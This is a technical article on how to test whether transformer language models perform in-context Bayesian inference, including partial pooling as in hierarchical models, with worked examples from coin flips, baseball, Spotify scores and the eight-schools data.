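# Testing Transformer Language Models for In-Context Bayesian Inference Against Hierarchical Models

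## Bayesian updating, hierarchical models and learning from a prompt

Transformers, the neural networks behind language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, change their predictions as they read a prompt, although their stored parameters stay fixed. The hypothesis of in-context Bayesian inference is that these changes follow Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of data. In a stronger version of the hypothesis, a transformer behaves like a hierarchical model, which statisticians use to let many small, related data sets inform one another. Evidence about one word in a prompt should then also shift the transformer's predictions after related words, by an amount that one can calculate in advance.

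### What sits in the weights and what comes from the prompt

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During training, it makes these predictions on a large body of text. After each batch, an algorithm compares the predictions with the tokens that actually followed and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. A user then supplies a prompt, and the model predicts how it continues.

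A language model's predictions draw on two kinds of learning. In-weights learning stores regularities of the training text in the model's weights, such as the tendency of "Paris" to follow "the capital of France is". In-context learning is a change in predictions caused by the text of the prompt while the weights stay fixed. For example, if a prompt pairs the made-up word "dax" with "red" four times, "red" becomes a likely continuation after the fifth "dax", even though the model did not see this pairing in training.

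In ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a model is using the prompt or statistics stored in its weights, because a prompt usually resembles something in the training data. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a way to separate the two in a small transformer. Each training sequence held four pairs of tokens, followed by a single token whose partner the model had to predict. The vocabulary had 16 common tokens and 64 rare ones. In one test, every token was rare, so the model could find the answer only by looking back at the matching pair in the sequence. In the other, every token was common and the matching pair was missing, so the model had only the statistics in its weights to use.

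*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) argues that we should expect training on next tokens to produce a system that learns from its input, because text reveals the right answer one token after each prediction, and predicting with that kind of feedback is what is needed to train a network to learn. The idea is older than transformers. Cotter and Conwell wrote about "fixed-weight learning" in the early 1990s, and in 2001 Hochreiter and colleagues trained an earlier type of sequence network to fit regressions from examples in its input. In *Learning without training* (2025), Dherin, Munn and colleagues showed that running a transformer block with a prompt is mathematically equivalent to running it without the prompt after a small change to some of its weights, though the stored weights stay the same.

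*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) describes a setting that separates what a model can learn in training from what it must learn from the prompt. Each training sequence records the flips of a new coin with a newly drawn bias. Training can teach the model what the coins have in common, which is that the flips of one coin are independent and how often each bias occurs. No amount of training can reveal the bias of the next coin, so the model has to estimate it from the flips in the prompt.

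### One coin

Let θ be the unknown probability that a coin lands heads. The *prior* is a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value of θ is before any flips. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which covers the numbers between 0 and 1, has mean α/(α + β), and gets narrower as α and β grow. *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a chapter of the textbook Bayes Rules!, points out that Beta(1,1) is flat, meaning every value of θ is equally plausible.

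Now the coin lands heads 5 times in 32 flips. The *likelihood* is the probability of that result for each possible θ. It is about 0.19 if θ is 0.15, and about 1 in 21,000 if the coin is fair. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the product so that it sums to one over all values of θ. The result is the *posterior*, the distribution over θ after the data:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; 1 \times \theta^{5}(1-\theta)^{27}$$

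The posterior is again a Beta distribution. The general rule is to add the number of heads to α and the number of tails to β, so 5 heads and 27 tails turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(6,28). Dogucu derives this rule in a few lines in *The Beta-Binomial Model*.

The *posterior predictive* is the probability of the next observation, averaged over the values of θ, each weighted by its posterior probability. For a single flip, the predicted probability of heads equals the posterior mean, 6/34, or about 0.18. This is slightly closer to one half than the raw frequency, 5/32, or about 0.16, because the flat prior has the same effect as observing one extra head and one extra tail. The averaging matters more when predicting several flips. The probability of two heads in a row is about 0.035, whereas squaring 6/34 gives about 0.031, because a first head would be evidence for a higher bias.

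A different prior gives a different answer from the same flips. One prior that Feder and Urbanke used allows only two biases, 0.2 and 0.8, with equal probability. After 5 heads in 32 flips, the odds in favour of 0.2 are more than ten trillion to one, and the probability of heads on the next flip is 0.20 to any measurable precision. Both 0.18 and 0.20 are correct answers, but for different populations of coins.

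Priors can also come from related data. In the textbook's running example, a campaign manager has 30 old polls that put a candidate's support at around 45%, and summarizes them as a Beta(45,55) prior. A new poll finds 30 supporters among 50 people. The rule gives Beta(75,75), so the estimate is 50%, which is closer to the old polls' 45% than to the new poll's 60%. The values 45 and 55 were chosen by trial and error so that the curve matched the spread of the old polls, whereas a hierarchical model estimates that spread from the data.

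### Rare contexts and common ones

This problem arises constantly in language. A few words are very frequent and most are rare, so most of the contexts in which a model must predict the next word occur too seldom for reliable estimates, as Kapatsinski (2026) notes in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*. Long before neural language models, engineers handled this problem in programs that predicted a word from the few words before it. When a stretch of text was too rare, these programs of the 1980s used a shorter one instead, or mixed the predictions of both.

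Suppose a text contains many code names, and each occurrence is followed by either A or B. Each code name is a *context*, a unit with its own unknown probability of A, and together the code names form a *group*. (Statistics textbooks usually call the single unit a group.) Across the group, A follows one time in five. One code name occurs 200 times. Another occurs twice, and A came next both times. What is the probability of A the next time the rare code name appears?

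With *no pooling*, a learner uses only each context's own data. After seeing two As in two observations, it estimates the probability of A as 1, or 3/4 with a flat prior. With *complete pooling*, the learner ignores the code names and predicts 0.2 everywhere, even for the common one, whose 200 occurrences may clearly show a different probability. *Partial pooling* combines each context's own data with the pooled data, and a hierarchical model is the standard way to set the balance. It has three layers: each observation depends on its context's own probability; those probabilities come from one common distribution; and the mean and spread of that distribution, its *hyperparameters*, are also unknown, so the model estimates them too.

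A sensible learner pools more when a context has few observations and when contexts behave alike. Suppose the true probability of A in a context is 0.2. The observed share of As will typically miss it by about 0.28 after two observations, as with the rare code name, and by about 0.03 after 200, as with the common one. The group average misses by however much contexts differ from one another. If they differ by about 0.03, the group average is far more accurate than the observed share for the rare code name and about equally accurate for the common one. If they differ by 0.3, the group average is no better than the observed share for the rare code name and nearly useless for the common one.

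Complete pooling and no pooling both go wrong on real data. *Hierarchical Models are Exciting*, a chapter of *Bayes Rules!*, analyzes 252 race results from 36 runners in their fifties and sixties. With complete pooling, the model estimates that times rise by only 0.27 minutes per year of age, although almost all the runners were slowing down faster than that. With no pooling, it predicts that one runner will keep speeding up past 60, because that runner's five races happened to get quicker.

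Partial pooling does not always give the best predictions, however. A case study for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, uses 18 baseball players' first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict the rest of it. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits in those at-bats. No pooling puts his chance of a hit at 0.40, complete pooling at 0.27 and partial pooling at 0.32; he went on to make 127 hits in 367 at-bats, or 0.35. For Billy Williams, who started with 10 hits and then batted 0.33, complete pooling gave the closest of the three estimates. Over all 18 players, the estimates without pooling miss by about 0.06 on average, and those with partial or complete pooling by about 0.03. The players were similar enough, and 45 at-bats are noisy enough, that giving every player the same estimate was about as accurate as partial pooling.

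Every player in that data set had the same number of at-bats, so showing the effect of rarity requires other data, such as the popularity scores of songs on Spotify. *(Normal) Hierarchical Models without Predictors*, also from Bayes Rules!, compares Lil Skies, with 3 songs averaging 79.3, and Camila Cabello, with 38 songs averaging 77.1, against an overall mean of 58.4. The overall mean gets about 22% of the weight in the prediction for Lil Skies and about 2% in the one for Cabello, so the model predicts a higher score for Cabello's next song even though Lil Skies has the higher average. The model can also predict a score for an artist with no songs in the data, which a no-pooling model cannot do, but the 80% prediction interval is wide, from 26 to 79, compared with 51 to 88 for an artist with 40 songs.

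### Order, surprise and distance

Three more terms come up whenever someone compares a transformer with calculations like these.

Observations are *exchangeable* if reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Under the flat prior, heads-tails-tails, tails-heads-tails and tails-tails-heads each have probability 1/12, so only the counts matter. The flips are still not independent, since after one head the chance of another is 2/3. Hierarchical models also treat the parameters of the contexts as exchangeable. According to the lecture notes *Hierarchical Models*, the joint distribution of these parameters must not depend on the labels, so swapping two code names' labels along with their data should change nothing else.

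*Log loss* measures how bad a prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. The logarithm here is to base 2, so the unit is the bit. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 6/34 has a loss of 2.50 bits if the coin lands heads and 0.28 bits if it lands tails. Language models train on the same loss, though the base of the logarithm may differ.

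*Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when the outcomes follow another. If the true probability of heads is 6/34, predicting 0.25 adds an average of 0.022 bits of loss per flip, and predicting 0.5 adds 0.33 bits.

Feder and Urbanke use these quantities to compare a transformer with a *reference predictor*, the explicitly computed Bayesian prediction. The transformer's extra expected log loss over the reference is its *gap to Bayes*. The reference is computed from the prior without the coin's actual bias, so it is often wrong about a particular coin, and a transformer can have lower loss on coins of one chosen bias. Over coins drawn from the prior, though, no predictor given the same flips has a lower expected loss than the reference, and the gap is the average KL divergence between the two sets of predictions.

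### From the coin to the transformer

Some evidence already supports the view that a prompt serves as data for a Bayesian calculation. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, researchers proposed that every document has a hidden "concept" (its topic, its format, the way its parts relate), that a model must infer this concept to predict the next token well, and that worked examples in a prompt narrow it down in the same way. They pointed to experiments on 12 language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. Replacing the correct answers in a prompt's examples with random ones from the same set of answers barely reduced accuracy, whereas using unrelated input sentences, or random English words as answers, reduced it by up to 16 percentage points more. On the Bayesian reading, the examples only have to identify a task that the model met in training, and their inputs and format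 provide much of the information needed to do so. This reading is plausible, but the experiments compared accuracies only with each other, not with a computed posterior, so any system that recognises familiar tasks could have produced the same pattern, whatever rule it used.

They also do not address pooling. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes hierarchical models and prompting in the same way, since both use information about the case at hand to adapt a prediction to it. In a hierarchical model, however, a statistician decides beforehand which observations belong together, while a prompt includes no such decision.

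A stricter test of whether a transformer follows Bayes' rule would put the 32 flips in a prompt and compare the model's probability of heads with 6/34. For a transformer trained only on coins with uniformly distributed biases, any other number is an error. For a pretrained model, one trained on a large general body of text, the prior is unknown, so an answer of 0.25 need not be an error. Bayes' rule gives exactly that answer under a Beta(6,6) prior, which favours roughly fair coins.

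## Stating the hypothesis and choosing what counts as a group

"The model is Bayesian" is too vague to test, because the same answer can be right under one prior and wrong under another. A tester has to name the unknown quantity and the prior over it, and say whether the claim covers only the model's predictions or also how it arrives at them. For a hierarchical hypothesis, the tester must also decide which observations belong to one context and which contexts form a group.

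The unknown quantity here is something hidden in the task, such as the bias of a coin, and the posterior is over that quantity. The network's weights are fixed, whereas some researchers treat them as uncertain and compute a posterior over them. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) makes the same distinction for its experiments, in which the unknown is, for example, the hidden state of the process that produces the tokens.

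### Four claims

The hypothesis can then mean any of four things, each of which takes more evidence than the one before:

1. The model's predictions match the posterior predictive for a stated family of sources (coins with independent flips, say) and a stated prior.
2. The predictions still match when a tester changes the order of the observations, the source that produces them or the number of contexts.
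3. Researchers can read posterior quantities, such as the odds between two hypotheses, from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading a prompt.
4. The model uses those quantities to make its predictions.

Researchers usually check whether a model's predictions match Bayesian predictions by averaging the gap between them over many prompts drawn from the prior. This average can hide errors on unusual prompts. For example, five heads can fall among 32 flips in 201,376 orders, and all five heads come first in only one of them. A model could be badly wrong on that prompt and its average gap would barely change. The reference predictor gives a 6/34 probability of heads on the next flip after any of these orders, so a tester can choose unusual orders and check them directly.

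*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) derives this requirement for transformers that choose actions after reading a record of past actions and rewards. If each reward depends only on the action and a fixed unknown parameter, shuffling the record must not change the distribution of a Bayesian model's next choice. For many common types of reward, the distribution must also stay the same if the record is replaced with another that has the same sufficient statistic, a summary that contains everything the data reveal about the parameter. For coin flips, the numbers of heads and tails are a sufficient statistic.

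Changing the source is a harsher test because the Bayesian answer can then be inaccurate. Suppose a transformer trained only on coins with a 0.2 or 0.8 probability of heads is shown a fair coin that has landed heads 14 times in 32 flips. Under the training prior, the odds in favour of 0.2 are 256 to 1, and the reference predictor gives heads a probability of 0.202. A transformer that predicted 0.44 would be closer to the truth about this coin but would fail the test. Feder and Urbanke ran tests like this with more complicated sources, calculating in advance how much a predictor that keeps its training prior should lose.

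Testing claims about activations requires a different kind of experiment. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three tokens. One token showed the value of a two-valued cause and the other two showed its effects, in random order, so the cause was often hidden when the model had to predict. Suppose each effect agrees with the cause 80% of the time. One effect then gives odds of 4 to 1 about the cause, two that agree give 16 to 1, and two that disagree cancel out. They found a direction in the activations that tracked this evidence. When they altered the activations directly, the predictions shifted as Bayes' rule implies.

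The second step matters because a quantity can be present in the activations without affecting the output. This is a risk with coins because the number of heads so far determines the posterior. If a model keeps any kind of tally, a researcher can compute the posterior from its activations, whether or not the tally affects the output.

Not everyone thinks a test needs to go this far. Kapatsinski considers behaviour the proper level of comparison, since a system can carry out partial pooling in many ways and its performance depends on whether it does so. Feder and Urbanke also measure only predictions, but they caution that agreement in loss does not establish that a transformer computes a posterior. Matching predictions under a wide range of changes may be enough to forecast how a model will respond to a new kind of prompt, but it does not establish how the model works.

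### De Finetti's theorem

The first claim includes the words "a stated prior" because of a theorem that the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved around 1930. Take an endless exchangeable sequence of heads and tails. Then there is a probability distribution π over biases for which every sequence of *n* flips with *k* heads has the probability

$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\pi(\theta)$$

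This is the calculation of a Bayesian who believes the flips are independent given an unknown bias θ and has prior π over θ. Conversely, flips that follow this formula are exchangeable, since it depends only on *k* and *n*. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) credits Hewitt and Savage with the most general version, which covers far more than binary outcomes. *More Uses of Exchangeability* (Aldous, 2009) describes the Bayesian assumption and the assumption of exchangeable data as logically equivalent.

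A predictor can qualify as Bayesian without stating a prior or applying Bayes' rule, as an old urn puzzle shows. The urn starts with one white and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back together with another of the same colour. After 5 white draws in 32, the urn holds 6 white balls out of 34, so the chance of white on the next draw is 6/34. This is also the Bayesian answer for a coin with a flat prior on its bias. Fortini and Petrone (2024) show more generally, in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, that starting the urn with other numbers of balls produces other Beta priors.

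Any exchangeable predictor of coin flips is therefore Bayesian for some prior. This includes a program that always answers 0.5, because its prior puts all the probability on a fair coin. So showing that a model is "Bayesian for some prior" does not show that it learns anything.

The problem is worse without the restriction to exchangeable sequences. Fortini and Petrone note that any choice of predictions, one for every possible past, defines a single probability distribution over whole sequences. The predictions of a language model that outputs next-token probabilities are therefore the conditional probabilities of such a distribution, and in this sense every such model is Bayesian, however poor its predictions.

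A test can avoid this problem in two ways. The tester can name the family and the prior in advance and compare numbers, which works well when the tester also generated the training data. Otherwise, the tester can name only the family and check a property that holds for every prior within it.

Fortini and Petrone give two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a prediction rule to produce an exchangeable sequence. The prediction must not depend on the order of past observations, and swapping the next two observations must not change their joint probability. A rule that sets the probability of heads halfway between the observed frequency of heads and one half meets the first condition, because it uses only the counts, but fails the second. After a single head, it gives "heads, then tails" a probability of 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, and "tails, then heads" a probability of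 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.13. No prior over the bias of a coin produces these predictions. The urn's rule gives both orders a probability of 1/6.

The halfway rule also breaks a weaker requirement, the martingale property. Under this property, if a model generates further observations from its own predictions, its prediction must stay the same on average. After one head, the rule predicts heads with probability 0.75. If it then generates one more flip, its next prediction averages 0.69. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested pretrained models for this property because any Bayesian model of exchangeable data must have it.

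If a model clearly fails the test, that rules out every prior in the family, but the model could still be doing Bayesian inference in a wider family, such as one where a coin's bias drifts over time. Drift may be a reasonable assumption for a model trained on ordinary text. If the model passes, the test still doesn't show which prior it uses.

### Recovering a prior from predictions

Fortini and Petrone also note that the prior in de Finetti's theorem is unique, so only one prior would fit a model's predictions after every possible sequence. A real test has far fewer predictions, and many priors can fit the same one. After 5 heads in 32 flips, for example, Beta(6,6), Beta(5,3) and Beta(10,18) all give exactly 0.25 as the probability of heads on the next flip. After 27 heads in 32 flips, their predictions differ, at 0.75, 0.80 and 0.62.

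Varying the counts does not help if the comparison discards part of the prediction. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give an example of estimating two regression coefficients from a single data point. A bell-shaped prior and a prior that favours coefficients at or near zero both give an average estimate of 0.5 for each coefficient. At a new input, the two predictive distributions also have the same average, but one has a single peak and the other has two, so a researcher who compared only averages would miss the difference.

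For coins, the probability of heads on the next flip depends only on the mean of the posterior, so it cannot be used to infer the posterior's width. The probabilities of longer continuations also depend on the width. For example, two heads in a row are slightly more likely under the posterior Beta(6,28) than if the bias is known to be 6/34. Falck and colleagues also note that identifying a model's uncertainty about the bias requires longer sequences generated by the model, not just one-step predictions.

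The theorem applies to infinite sequences, and prompts are short. Suppose someone draws twice without replacement from two cards, one marked heads and the other tails. Both orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable, but the results always differ. No prior over a coin's bias can produce this, because under every such prior two flips are at least as likely to match as to differ. So when a prompt contains only a few observations, a model's predictions can be independent of their order without being consistent with any prior over a coin's bias.

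### From one coin to several

De Finetti also considered two coins. If they look exactly alike, one might treat all the flips as exchangeable, which is complete pooling. If they have nothing in common, one coin's flips are irrelevant to the other, and there should be no pooling. If they look almost alike, one coin's flips still bear on the other, but less directly than the other's own flips do. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) reports that de Finetti saw this as a type of reasoning by analogy.

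Statisticians call such data partially exchangeable because one may reorder the flips of each coin but not exchange flips between coins. A version of the theorem for this case guarantees a joint prior over all the biases, and any influence of one coin on another comes from that prior. But this prior can treat the biases as independent, so partial exchangeability alone does not imply pooling. A hierarchical model is one choice of joint prior, which makes the contexts themselves exchangeable by giving their biases a common, unknown distribution.

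Write *y<sub>j</sub>* for the data from context *j*, *θ<sub>j</sub>* for its parameter and *λ* for the hyperparameters. If the hyperparameters have a known value *λ*<sub>0</sub>, the probability of all the data is a product with one factor per context:

$$P(y_1,\ldots,y_M)=\prod_{j=1}^{M}\int p(y_j\mid\theta_j)\,p(\theta_j\mid\lambda_0)\,d\theta_j$$

Data from one context then have no effect on predictions in another. If the hyperparameters are unknown, with a prior *h*, one has to average over them after multiplying:

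$$P(y_1,\ldots,y_M)=\int\left[\prod_{j=1}^{M}\int p(y_j\mid\theta_j)\,p(\theta_j\mid\lambda)\,d\theta_j\right]h(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

The outer integral makes the contexts dependent on one another, because data from any one of them change which values of λ are plausible, and λ affects all the others.

In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one, so each current symbol is a context with its own row of probabilities. Two experiments use prompts with many such contexts, but only one calls for pooling among them. Aswadi and colleagues draw the rows independently from a known distribution, so the correct prediction after one symbol ignores what followed the others. In Feder and Urbanke's "shared-base" source, all the rows are variations on one unknown distribution, so what followed one symbol helps predict what will follow the others.

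What counts as a group depends on background knowledge as well as on layout. Fortini and Petrone describe a clinical trial in several hospitals. If all the hospitals give the same treatment, swapping their labels loses no information, and an ordinary hierarchical model is suitable. If they give different doses, the labels carry information, and data from one hospital should have more influence on the estimates for hospitals with similar doses. A pretrained model may have learned that blocks labelled "Monday" and "Tuesday" resemble each other more than blocks labelled "Monday" and "Saturday". If so, a reference predictor that treats all the labels as interchangeable is the wrong standard for testing it.

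### Three assignments of contexts and groups

One example uses many bags of coins, of two equally common kinds. In a low bag, the coins' biases follow Beta(2,8), with a mean of 0.2. In a high bag, they follow Beta(8,2), with a mean of 0.8. An experimenter can use these bags to train a transformer in three ways, and pooling means something different in each.

| | (a) Pooling during training | (b) One context per prompt | (c) Pooling within the prompt |
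|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Flips of the same named coins, again and again | Each sequence: flips of one new coin from a heap of all the bags' coins | Each sequence: flips of several labelled coins from one new bag |
| One context | A named coin | The coin in the prompt | One of the labelled coins |
| The group | The named coins of one bag | All the coins in the heap | The coins in the prompt |
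| What training can store in the weights | Each coin's bias and the distribution in its bag | The distribution of biases in the heap | How common each kind of bag is, and the distribution of biases in each |
| What the model must infer while reading | Nothing further | The coin's bias | The kind of bag and each coin's bias |

When pooling happens during training, the prompt can be as short as "bag 3, coin 17". Suppose bag 3 is a low bag, and the training text contains only two flips of coin 17, both heads. A learner that had inferred the bag's distribution from its other coins would predict heads with probability 4/12, or 0.33, well below the coin's own record and somewhat above the bag's average. Kapatsinski's study of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, examines this kind of pooling, with made-up words in place of coins.

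With one context per prompt, the coins are unnamed and each one is new. The model's weights can store the distribution of biases in the heap, an equal mixture of Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,2), but the model has to infer each coin's bias from its flips. After 8 heads in 10 flips, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is 0.795. Most experiments with a known prior, including Feder and Urbanke's coins, have this form.

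When the prompt contains a group, the weights cannot hold the distribution of the current bag, because the bag is new. Suppose coin 1 lands heads 8 times in 10 flips. The odds that this is a high bag are then about 60 to 1, and the probability of heads for coin 2, not yet flipped, rises from 0.50 to 0.79. The hyperparameter here has only two values, low and high. In a fuller model, the mean and spread of the bag could each take any value in a range. Feder and Urbanke's shared-base source is a case of this kind, as is the task in *Universal priors* (2026), where a transformer trained on data from many priors has to match an explicit hierarchical estimator.

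### What one assignment can show about another

The transformer trained on the heap and the one trained on whole bags should both predict 0.795 for coin 1 and differ only at coin 2. The correct prediction for coin 2 is 0.50 if the coins come independently from the heap, because coin 1 is then irrelevant, and 0.79 if they come from one bag. An experiment with a single coin per prompt cannot distinguish these two cases, however closely the transformer matches the reference. A transformer trained on single coins has also never had to predict a second one, so its training does not favor either answer.

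A model with a fixed, known prior also pulls its predictions towards an average, so a pull alone doesn't show hierarchical inference. With a single coin, the flat prior alone moved the prediction from 5/32 to 6/34. To show pooling within the prompt, a tester has to hold one context's data fixed, change the data in the others, and see whether the prediction for the fixed context moves by the right amount.

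Pooling during training is yet another process. Kapatsinski suggests that a network at first represents all contexts alike and separates them only as much as it must to predict their different outcomes. It would separate a rare coin only slightly from its group, so its prediction for that coin would stay close to its prediction for the group. This would produce partial pooling through changes to the weights, which would stop when training ends. To pool information about a new bag in its prompt, a transformer needs a method that works with fixed weights, and success with familiar coins is not evidence that it has one.

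The four claims apply to each assignment separately. For example, Mohammadpour and Franke's interventions are evidence that their small transformers use a posterior quantity, but that quantity concerns one hidden cause within a group of three tokens. The strength of the link between cause and effect recurred throughout training, so the models could store it in their weights. The experiment does not show whether a transformer represents the mean or spread of a new group.

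A pretrained model can use all three kinds of learning in the same prompt. Its training text contains recurring words, documents with their own topics, and tables or lists in which related entries share a pattern. Made-up labels remove most of what the model could know about the individual contexts, but it still has expectations about how much labelled things usually have in common.

### Other meanings of "hierarchical"

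Authors use the word "hierarchical" for several structures that involve no pooling between contexts. Aswadi and colleagues call their training data hierarchical because they draw a task from a prior and then draw observations given that task. As in the heap of coins, there are two levels, but the top distribution is fixed and each prompt contains only one task.

Falck and colleagues raise the possibility that a language model has a hierarchical Bayesian model of different activities, such as learning from a list of data points or taking part in a dialogue. The top-level unknown would then be the kind of task. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on a similar mixture, drawn from three families of sources, and called this "pooled" training, meaning that the training data were mixed. A model can identify the right family from the evidence in its prompt even when one context in that family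 gives no information about another.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses an upper level that is further removed from the prompt. Suppose a transformer is trained on a fixed collection of 16 coins. One Bayesian predictor would infer which of the 16 it is seeing, and another would allow for any bias that the source of those coins could produce. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the transformer's predictions as a weighted average of the two, with weights that depend on the amount of training and the number of coins. They call the account hierarchical because the predictors being averaged are themselves Bayesian. The weights describe what the network has learned by a given point in training, and evidence about one coin in the prompt still does not affect predictions about another.

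## Computing what a hierarchical model would predict

To calculate how far evidence from one context should shift a prediction in another, a tester must choose a distribution for the observations and another for the contexts' parameters. The arithmetic is simplest for normally distributed measurements, and most of the results also hold for binary tokens.

### One context in a known group

Suppose the observations in context *j* vary around a mean θ<sub>j</sub> with variance σ², and the means of the contexts vary around a group mean μ with variance τ². So σ² is the noise within a context, and τ² measures how much contexts differ. For now, only θ<sub>j</sub> is unknown. After *n<sub>j</sub>* observations with average ȳ<sub>j</sub>, Bayes' rule gives

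$$p(\theta_j\mid y_j)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{n_j(\bar y_j-\theta_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\theta_j-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

The first factor is the likelihood and the second is the prior. Both exponents are quadratic in θ<sub>j</sub>, and so is their sum, which makes the posterior normal too. Its precision (one divided by the variance) is the sum of the two precisions, n<sub>j</sub>/σ² + 1/τ². Its mean is an average of ȳ<sub>j</sub> and μ, weighted by those precisions:

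$$\hat\theta_j=w_j\,\bar y_j+(1-w_j)\,\mu,\qquad w_j=\frac{n_j\tau^2}{n_j\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

The posterior variance of θ<sub>j</sub> works out as (1 − w<sub>j</sub>)τ². The next observation has its own noise as well, so the predictive variance is (1 − w<sub>j</sub>)τ² + σ². With σ² = 4, a group mean of 10 and an observed average of 14, the results are:

| τ² | n | Weight on own data | Estimate | Predictive variance |
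|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 11.33 | 4.67 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.83 | 13.33 | 4.17 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 12.67 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.95 | 13.81 | 4.19 |

Setting τ² to zero gives complete pooling, and letting it grow without limit gives no pooling. The estimate changes a lot between rows, but the predictive variance changes only a little because most of it is noise that more data cannot remove. If a transformer pools by the wrong amount, the error will therefore be easier to see in the centre of its predictions than in their width.

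### Where the number of contexts comes in

Kapatsinski points out that the textbook formula for this weight has no term for the number of contexts. The number still matters because in practice μ is unknown and has to be estimated from the contexts.

The average of context *j* varies around μ with variance τ² + σ²/n<sub>j</sub>: the context differs from the group, and its average differs from its own mean. Under a flat prior on μ, the posterior of μ is normal, with mean and variance

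$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_j\lambda_j\bar y_j}{\sum_j\lambda_j},\qquad v_\mu=\frac{1}{\sum_j\lambda_j},\qquad \lambda_j=\frac{1}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_j}$$

With two observations per context, σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, each λ<sub>j</sub> is 1/3, so the variance of μ after *J* contexts is 3/*J*. The variance of a prediction for a new context is 3/*J* + 1 + 4, where the terms are the uncertainty about μ, the variance between contexts, and the noise. It falls from 6 with three contexts to 5.1 with thirty, and approaches 5 as *J* grows.

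For a context that already has data, the estimate uses μ̂ in place of μ, and the posterior variance grows to (1 − w<sub>j</sub>)τ² + (1 − w<sub>j</sub>)²v<sub>μ</sub>. In the example, the variance is 1.11 with three contexts and 0.71 with thirty, compared with 0.67 if μ were known. The context's own data now enter the estimate twice, directly and through μ̂. Their total weight is 0.56 with three contexts and 0.36 with thirty, so the estimate depends less on them when there are more contexts, even though w<sub>j</sub> is the same.

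These formulas also give the influence of one context on another. If the average of one other context rises by 3, the estimate for this context should rise by 0.67 when there are three contexts and by 0.07 when there are thirty.

The λ<sub>j</sub> also limit how much a single common context can influence the group mean. With τ² = 1, a context with 200 observations gets a weight of 0.98 and a context with two gets 0.33. The larger context has about three times the influence despite having a hundred times as much data, because it is still one draw from the group, however precisely one measures it.

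### When the spread is unknown

The context averages also carry information about τ². If they differ by more than noise alone would produce, the excess is evidence of real differences between contexts. But τ² appears in every weight, and the prediction averaged over τ² has no closed-form expression.

The lecture notes *Hierarchical Gaussian Models* solve this with a grid. For each of 1,000 values of τ², one computes μ̂ and v<sub>μ</sub> as above and then a score. With a flat prior on μ, the score is

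$$f(\tau^2)=p(\tau^2)\,\sqrt{v_\mu}\,\prod_{j=1}^{J}\sqrt{\lambda_j}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda_j(\bar y_j-\hat\mu)^2}{2}\right)$$

On an evenly spaced grid of τ² values, dividing each value's score by the sum of the scores gives that value's posterior probability. The reference prediction is the average of the 1,000 predictions, weighted by these probabilities.

The notes apply the method to a classic data set on coaching for the SAT, an American college admission test, at eight schools. The estimated gains ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors between 9 and 18. The posterior mean of τ is about 4.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5. School A had the gain of 28, with a standard error of 15, but the model estimates its gain at 8.65, and its estimates for all eight schools lie between 5 and 9. School A's estimate is so far below 28 because, with that standard error and τ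 = 4.5, the school's own result gets a weight of about 8%.

With so few contexts, the prior on τ affects the answer. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) shows serious problems with the inverse-gamma priors that many statisticians had used as a neutral choice. He suggests a uniform prior on τ, or a half-t prior when there are few groups. A pretrained model's prior is unknown, so a careful tester would compute the reference under several priors.

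### Averaging over hyperparameters or plugging in estimates

A common shortcut, called the plug-in method or empirical Bayes, is to estimate μ and τ² from the data and then treat the estimates as known. The full Bayesian method averages over the hyperparameters instead. *Universal priors* trained its transformer on empirical Bayes problems.

The plug-in method often predicts well. *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (Koenker and Gu, 2024) describes its best-known version, the James–Stein estimator, which shrinks every observed average towards zero by a factor computed from the data. For three or more averages with equal, known noise, the estimator's total expected squared error is smaller than that of the raw averages, whatever the true means are, although individual estimates can get worse.

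Bakshy, Sekhon and a third author (2019), in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, tested a version that pulls estimates towards the overall average, using simulations based on 17 Facebook experiments that each compared between 3 and 72 variants of a message. This shrinkage reduced the total squared error by around 15% on average. Three variants were enough for some improvement, and about ten gave nearly the full improvement. The estimates that became less accurate were mostly those for extreme variants.

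However, plugging in point estimates of μ and τ² understates uncertainty. Bakshy and Sekhon split the posterior variance of a context's mean into the plug-in variance, a part due to uncertainty about μ, and a part due to uncertainty about τ². The last part grows with the square of the context's distance from the overall average, so plugging in understates uncertainty most for unusual contexts.

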